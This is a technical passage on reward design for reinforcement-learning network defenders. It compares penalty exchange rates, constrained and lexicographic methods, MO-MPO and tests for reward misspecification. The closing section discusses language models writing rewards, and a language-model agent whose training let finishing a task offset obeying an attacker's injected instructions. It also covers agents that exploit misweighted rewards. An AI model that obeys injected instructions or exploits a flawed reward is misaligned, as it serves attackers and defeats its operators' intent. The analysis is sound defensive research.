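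Bates and colleagues give a simplified version of Yawning Titan's default reward that omits some conditions. Doing nothing earns half a point, so the effective penalty for any other action is half a point larger than its listed penalty.

| Action | Listed reward | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 | 0 |
| Scan the network | 0 | −0.5 |
| Restore a node | −1 | −1.5 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 | −8.5 |
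| Isolate a node | −10 | −10.5 |

The penalty for isolating a machine is therefore seven times the penalty for restoring one, not ten times, and scanning now carries a penalty too. The penalty for adding a fake machine is nearly six times that for a restore, which seems odd for an action that interrupts nobody. Bates and colleagues find no clear justification for any of these penalty sizes.

The same reward subtracts 1 point per compromised machine, but only when more than 30 per cent of the network is compromised. On a network of ten machines, an attacker can hold three without any penalty to the defender, and taking a fourth brings a penalty of 4 points a step. On fifty machines, the attacker can hold fifteen without penalty, and taking a sixteenth brings a penalty of 16 points a step. If isolating a machine keeps the attacker below the threshold, the penalties avoided exceed the 10-point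 penalty for isolation after three steps on the small network and after one on the large network. A designer who settled on that 10-point penalty using ten machines would therefore get a defender with different priorities on fifty. A defender that does nothing while an attacker holds 30 per cent of the network also earns the same half point as one with a clean network, although few operators would let an attacker keep that much of their network indefinitely.

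### Comparing whole incidents

Setting the value of each event separately can mislead even a careful designer. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, although the agent would maximise the total reward over time. The study found that this led to rewards that did not specify the intended task. In Yawning Titan, an agent earns half a point for each step it does nothing. Over 100 steps that adds up to 50 points, as much as the penalty for five isolations at 10 points each.

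A designer can catch such errors by describing two complete incidents, asking the operator which is worse, and then adding up the rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies preference checks to rewards for self-driving cars. That 2021 study is useful here because the method carries over directly. Here are two incidents on CAGE 2:

- **Occupation:** an attacker holds four user hosts for 100 steps and goes no further. The loss is 40 points.
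- **Raid:** an attacker holds a user host for six steps, two enterprise servers for four steps each and the operational server for two, and disrupts the factory once. The defender then restores all four machines. The loss is 24.6 points.

The occupation scores worse than the disruption under the CAGE 2 reward, with or without a discount factor of 0.99. A factory manager might well consider the disruption worse. If so, the designer can raise the disruption penalty until the order reverses. Without discounting, this requires a penalty above 25.4.

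Designers should also add up the rewards for any sequence of actions that returns the network to its starting state. In the first proactive reward that a language model wrote for Mukherjee and colleagues, placing a decoy earned 20 points and removing one lost 10. If we ignore the smaller recurring rewards, an agent could gain 10 points by placing a decoy and then removing it, without making the network safer.

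These checks should use effective weights, because if the training code clips rewards or normalises each component separately, the agent learns from different exchange rates than the ones the operator approved.

### Limits in place of weights

Some operators cannot say how many restores a disruption is worth but do know how many restores they can tolerate in a day. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer enter that limit directly. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected security return of policy $\pi$, $C_k(\pi)$ the expected amount of some cost $k$ per episode, and $B_k$ its limit. The aim is to maximise $J(\pi)$ while keeping every $C_k(\pi)$ at or below $B_k$. The usual method turns this into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

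$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\bigl(C_k(\pi) - B_k\bigr)$$

The agent learns to increase $L$, while the training code adjusts each multiplier $\lambda_k$ after every batch of episodes:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{C}_k - B_k)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{C}_k$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier penalizes the cost, and it rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it. If the multiplier for restores settles at 8, the agent should restore a host only when doing so improves the security return by at least 8 points. The designer can then ask the operator to approve this exchange rate too.

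Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, applied this method to CAGE 4, where five agents defend a network together for 500 steps. The limits per episode were 50 restores, 10 restores without a visible alert and 20 firewall changes. Silva set these limits by hand as a test and does not recommend them for real networks.

| Defender | Average return | Restores per episode | Episodes with over 50 restores |
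|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Acts at random | −5,149 | 426 | 100% |
| Trained without limits | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| Trained with limits | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Fuller system with limits | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The defenders in the third and fourth rows share a graph-based design. The fuller system adds extra attention to the worst episodes, a model of the attacker, and a screen that can replace the agent's chosen action.

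The defender that does nothing has a higher return than either limited defender and makes no restores, so Silva is too generous in describing the lower returns as a trade-off for staying within the limits. The 200-point gap between the inactive defender and the better limited one may be chance, but there is no sign that either limited defender learned to defend the network. The defender without limits was weak too. Silva cites average returns of −113 for the best hand-written entry in the original CAGE 4 contest and −193 for the best learned one, though under a somewhat different set-up. Silva's results therefore cannot show how much protection a good defender would lose by keeping to 50 restores.

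It is also unclear how much effect the multipliers had. Silva's defenders also had a hard cut-off that blocked further restores once the limit was reached. If the cut-off was active throughout training, the count could barely pass 50, so the multiplier for restores could barely rise above zero. The fuller system's average of 48.2 looks like the result of an agent restoring until the cut-off stops it. Training one defender with only the multipliers and another with only the cut-off would separate their effects.

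An attacker who knows the cut-off could also exploit it by provoking 50 restores on unimportant machines, then taking over the servers once the defender can no longer restore anything.

The multiplier limits only the average number of restores per episode, so a defender that makes 20 restores in each of nine episodes and 300 in the tenth meets a limit of 50 while far exceeding it in one episode out of ten. The multiplier can also be slow to fall after rising too far. With Silva's step size of 0.01, an average of 355 restores raises it by 3.05 in one update, but an average of 15 lowers it by only 0.35. The agent may therefore stay too cautious about restoring for many updates after it has come within the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until the security reward has little effect on what the agent learns.

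The designer still has to choose what to count, where to set each limit and how to weight the terms in the security return. CAGE 4 already has an unlisted penalty for restores, which Rice and colleagues found, so adding a limit on restores restricts the same action twice.

### Strict priorities

An operator may instead insist that one objective always comes first. Lexicographic methods rank the objectives, and the agent finds the policies that do best on the top one, then picks whichever of those does best on the next.

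In the earlier example, the relaxed policy makes one restore and allows three steps of disruption, the moderate policy makes five and allows one, and the strict policy makes twenty and allows none. If disruption is ranked first, the defender picks the strict policy, and would do so even if that policy needed twenty thousand restores. A designer who finds this too extreme can allow some slack. If the defender may accept up to one step of disruption more than the minimum, it picks the moderate policy. But the amount of slack is itself an exchange rate between disruption and restores, and the designer has to justify it like any other.

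A defender that estimates action values with a neural network needs some slack, because its estimates for two actions are almost never exactly equal. Without slack, it would ignore the second objective and choose between actions based on tiny errors in its estimates for the first.

O'Driscoll and colleagues tried a lexicographic method on their enlarged CAGE 2 network. Training was slow, and the method's returns had not matched those of multi-objective PPO when they submitted the paper. They suggest that the method may suit hard limits better, because returns on the top objective varied little. They publish no figures for the method.

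Silva uses a strict ranking more narrowly, to choose a replacement when the system rejects an action. A second network predicts the risk that an action will lead the defender to break a limit within the next 100 steps. The system rejects an action if it would break a limit immediately or if the predicted risk of too many restores is above 5 per cent. It ranks the alternatives first by whether they break a limit, then by whether their predicted risk is above 5 per cent, and then by the size of the risks and the immediate cost. None of these criteria measures whether an action would stop the attacker, so the ranking favours low-cost actions such as doing nothing, even during a serious attack.

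### Giving each objective a share of influence

Weights are hard to set when the objectives come in different units, such as machines lost and minutes of downtime. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give each objective a limit on how far it may change the policy in one update. Their method, MO-MPO, trains a separate critic $Q_k$ for each objective. For each one it then looks for the action probabilities $q_k$ that most improve that objective, subject to

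$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_k(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\bigr] < \epsilon_k$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\epsilon_k$ is the objective's budget. The solution is

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

where the algorithm picks the temperature $\eta_k$ to fit the budget. Finally, it trains one new policy to match all the $q_k$ as closely as possible. If a designer multiplies one objective's rewards by 20, its $Q_k$ and its temperature both become 20 times larger, and $q_k$ does not change.

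Abdolmaleki and colleagues checked this on a choice between three actions, where two were each best for one objective and the third was a compromise. With equal preferences, both MO-MPO and a weighted sum learned the compromise. Multiplying the first objective's rewards by 20 did not change MO-MPO's choices, but the weighted sum switched to the action that was best for that objective, even when its weights favoured the other objective by nine to one.

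They also trained a simulated humanoid to run fast while using little energy, with a range of preferences between the two goals, and measured the hypervolume that the policies covered. With the original energy penalty, MO-MPO covered 18 per cent more than the weighted sum. When the penalty was ten times larger, MO-MPO covered about 2.7 times as much as the weighted sum, and the weighted sum with separate critics covered over ten times as much as the same algorithm with a single critic for the summed reward. This last result supports the view that splitting a reward can help an agent learn even when the weights stay the same.

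A budget of 0.01 for disruption and 0.002 for restores gives disruption more influence over each update, but it does not set how many restores the defender should accept to prevent one step of disruption. An operator who has approved an exchange rate of ten to one therefore cannot enter it. The method suits designers who can say only that one objective matters more than another, and they may still have to train many agents to find budgets that give acceptable behaviour.

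MO-MPO could also have trouble with rare events, for the same reason that separate normalisation does in language-model training. Once a defender has almost eliminated disruption, its actions hardly differ in how much disruption they cause. The algorithm still lowers the temperature until that objective uses its whole budget, so small errors in the critic can shift the policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MO-MPO on robots and simple games, where this may matter less than in network defence.

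### When a simple reward is enough

Bates and colleagues advise designers to start with a sparse reward that matches the goal. They say this reward should not depend only on a bad outcome, and the agent must receive it often enough to learn from it. O'Driscoll and colleagues prefer explicit objectives, so that users can change the trade-off later.

The right reward depends on the network. A reward of 1 for each clean step suits a network that starts clean and whose machines matter about equally and are easy to rebuild. In MiniCAGE, agents trained on this sparse positive reward made 66 restores in 100 steps. That may be fine if the machines are virtual and restart in seconds, but not if staff lose their work each time. These agents also allowed more disruption than agents trained on the default reward, which would rule them out for many factories.

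Network size is another limit. If each machine is clean 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a network of 1,000 machines is entirely clean 37 per cent of the time. With 10,000 machines, that falls to 0.005 per cent, so the agent would almost never receive the reward. Bates and colleagues leave open how well their approach scales to real networks.

Explicit weights are a better fit than a single sparse reward when the defender's own actions do harm or when priorities change. For *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) interviewed government and outside experts about what a deployable system would need. Two of the requirements were that operators can redirect or stop the system, and that it records its decisions and the reasons for them. A single sparse reward gives operators nothing to adjust. With separate objectives, they can switch between agents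 trained for different priorities or mix in another policy at run time, and the log can record which priorities were in force.

A designer could also add a single restore penalty to the sparse positive reward. With a penalty of 3, and ignoring discounting, a restore would be worthwhile if it brought more than three extra clean steps. The operator would then approve one rate instead of the three in CAGE 2. Nobody has tested whether this reward keeps the learning advantage of the sparse one.

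### Testing the trained defender

Approving the exchange rates does not guarantee that training will produce an agent that follows them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* set out a basic test in 2022, in which an agent is trained on one reward and scored on another that represents what people want. The study used nine faulty rewards in four environments. Some were misweighted, meaning that they contained the right components in the wrong proportions. In its traffic example, the true reward combines commuting time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. Giving acceleration too little weight leads to faster journeys and more pollution.

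*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found that an agent's behaviour sometimes changed abruptly once it became capable enough, and its true reward fell sharply. The paper calls these changes phase transitions. A weak defender may behave well under a badly weighted reward only because it has not found the policy that exploits it. Designers should therefore repeat their tests whenever they train for longer or use a larger network, even if the reward is the same.

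A good way to find such problems is to train agents with different weights, such as half and double the chosen disruption penalty, and then score every agent under every set of weights. It would suggest poor learning if an agent scored worse on its own reward than an agent trained on a different reward, or if raising only the disruption penalty increased disruption. Six of O'Driscoll and colleagues' eleven agents failed the first test.

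The training time for these sweeps grows quickly. O'Driscoll and colleagues needed four hours to train each agent, so five runs for each of their eleven pairs of weights would take 220 hours. Three objectives with the same steps of 0.1 give 66 combinations, which would take 264 hours even with one run each. A designer can save time by varying only the rates that the operator found hardest to judge.

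The algorithm needs to vary too. Booth and colleagues found that designers who search for a reward by trial and error can overfit it, so that it works well only under the conditions of the search. Results from Bates and colleagues show how this could happen in network defence. The table gives the average number of compromised machines in Yawning Titan when the defender moves first and has decoys.

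| Reward | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.27 | 2.12 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Dense negative | 2.98 | 0.77 |

A designer who tried only PPO would pick the sparse positive reward, while one who tried only DQN would pick the dense negative one. Neither could tell from those results alone whether the reward suited the task or just the algorithm.

The choice of attacker used in testing matters as much. Mujtaba and colleagues found that protecting critical servers reduced the ordinary reward much less when the attacker was not targeting those servers, so a trade-off that an operator approves after tests against one attacker may be unacceptable against another. Silva trained an attacker against each finished defender. In the worst case, the limited defenders' scores fell less than the unlimited defender's, but a defender that already scores about as badly as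 one that does nothing has less room to fall, so final scores are a better guide than the size of the drop.

Bates and colleagues also recommend varying which side moves first within a step, and reporting the worst results and the differences between training runs. They advise using their ground-truth score, but it should not be the only measure because it leaves out restores. Plain counts of restores, lost machines of each kind and steps of disruption let each operator decide how much each one matters. The results should include a defender that does nothing, since without that comparison Silva's limited defender would look like a success.

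### Language models as reward designers and as defenders

The audit matters more now that language models can write rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues gave a language model the existing reward file, asked it to act as an expert and told it to make the defender "more proactive". That instruction does not specify how large the reward terms should be relative to each other. The model produced one reward that rewarded decoys and another that penalised them. If the prompt asked for a particular ratio, such as how many decoys should count as much as one lost server, the operator could check the reward against it.

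Martinez and colleagues leave the language model out of the finished defender because consulting it during an attack would be too slow and create a new security risk. But the defender may still keep some priorities from the advice the model gave during training, so the tests have to cover those too.

When the defender is a language model, there may be no reward to inspect. Silva cites a prompted model that scored about −2,888 on CAGE 4, better than any defender Silva trained. Its priorities come from its original training and its instructions. An operator can still measure them by showing the model pairs of incidents like the raid and the occupation, and counting how many restores it makes for each disruption it prevents.

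Developers who do train such agents with rewards can ask the same questions as for CAGE 2. In Hu and colleagues' training, finishing one task offset one successful attack. An operator who rejects that trade-off could ask for a conditioned reward, which gives credit for the task only if the attack fails. An agent that finishes the task but obeys the attacker would then get 0 points, one that does nothing would get 1, and one that finishes the task without obeying the attacker would get 2.
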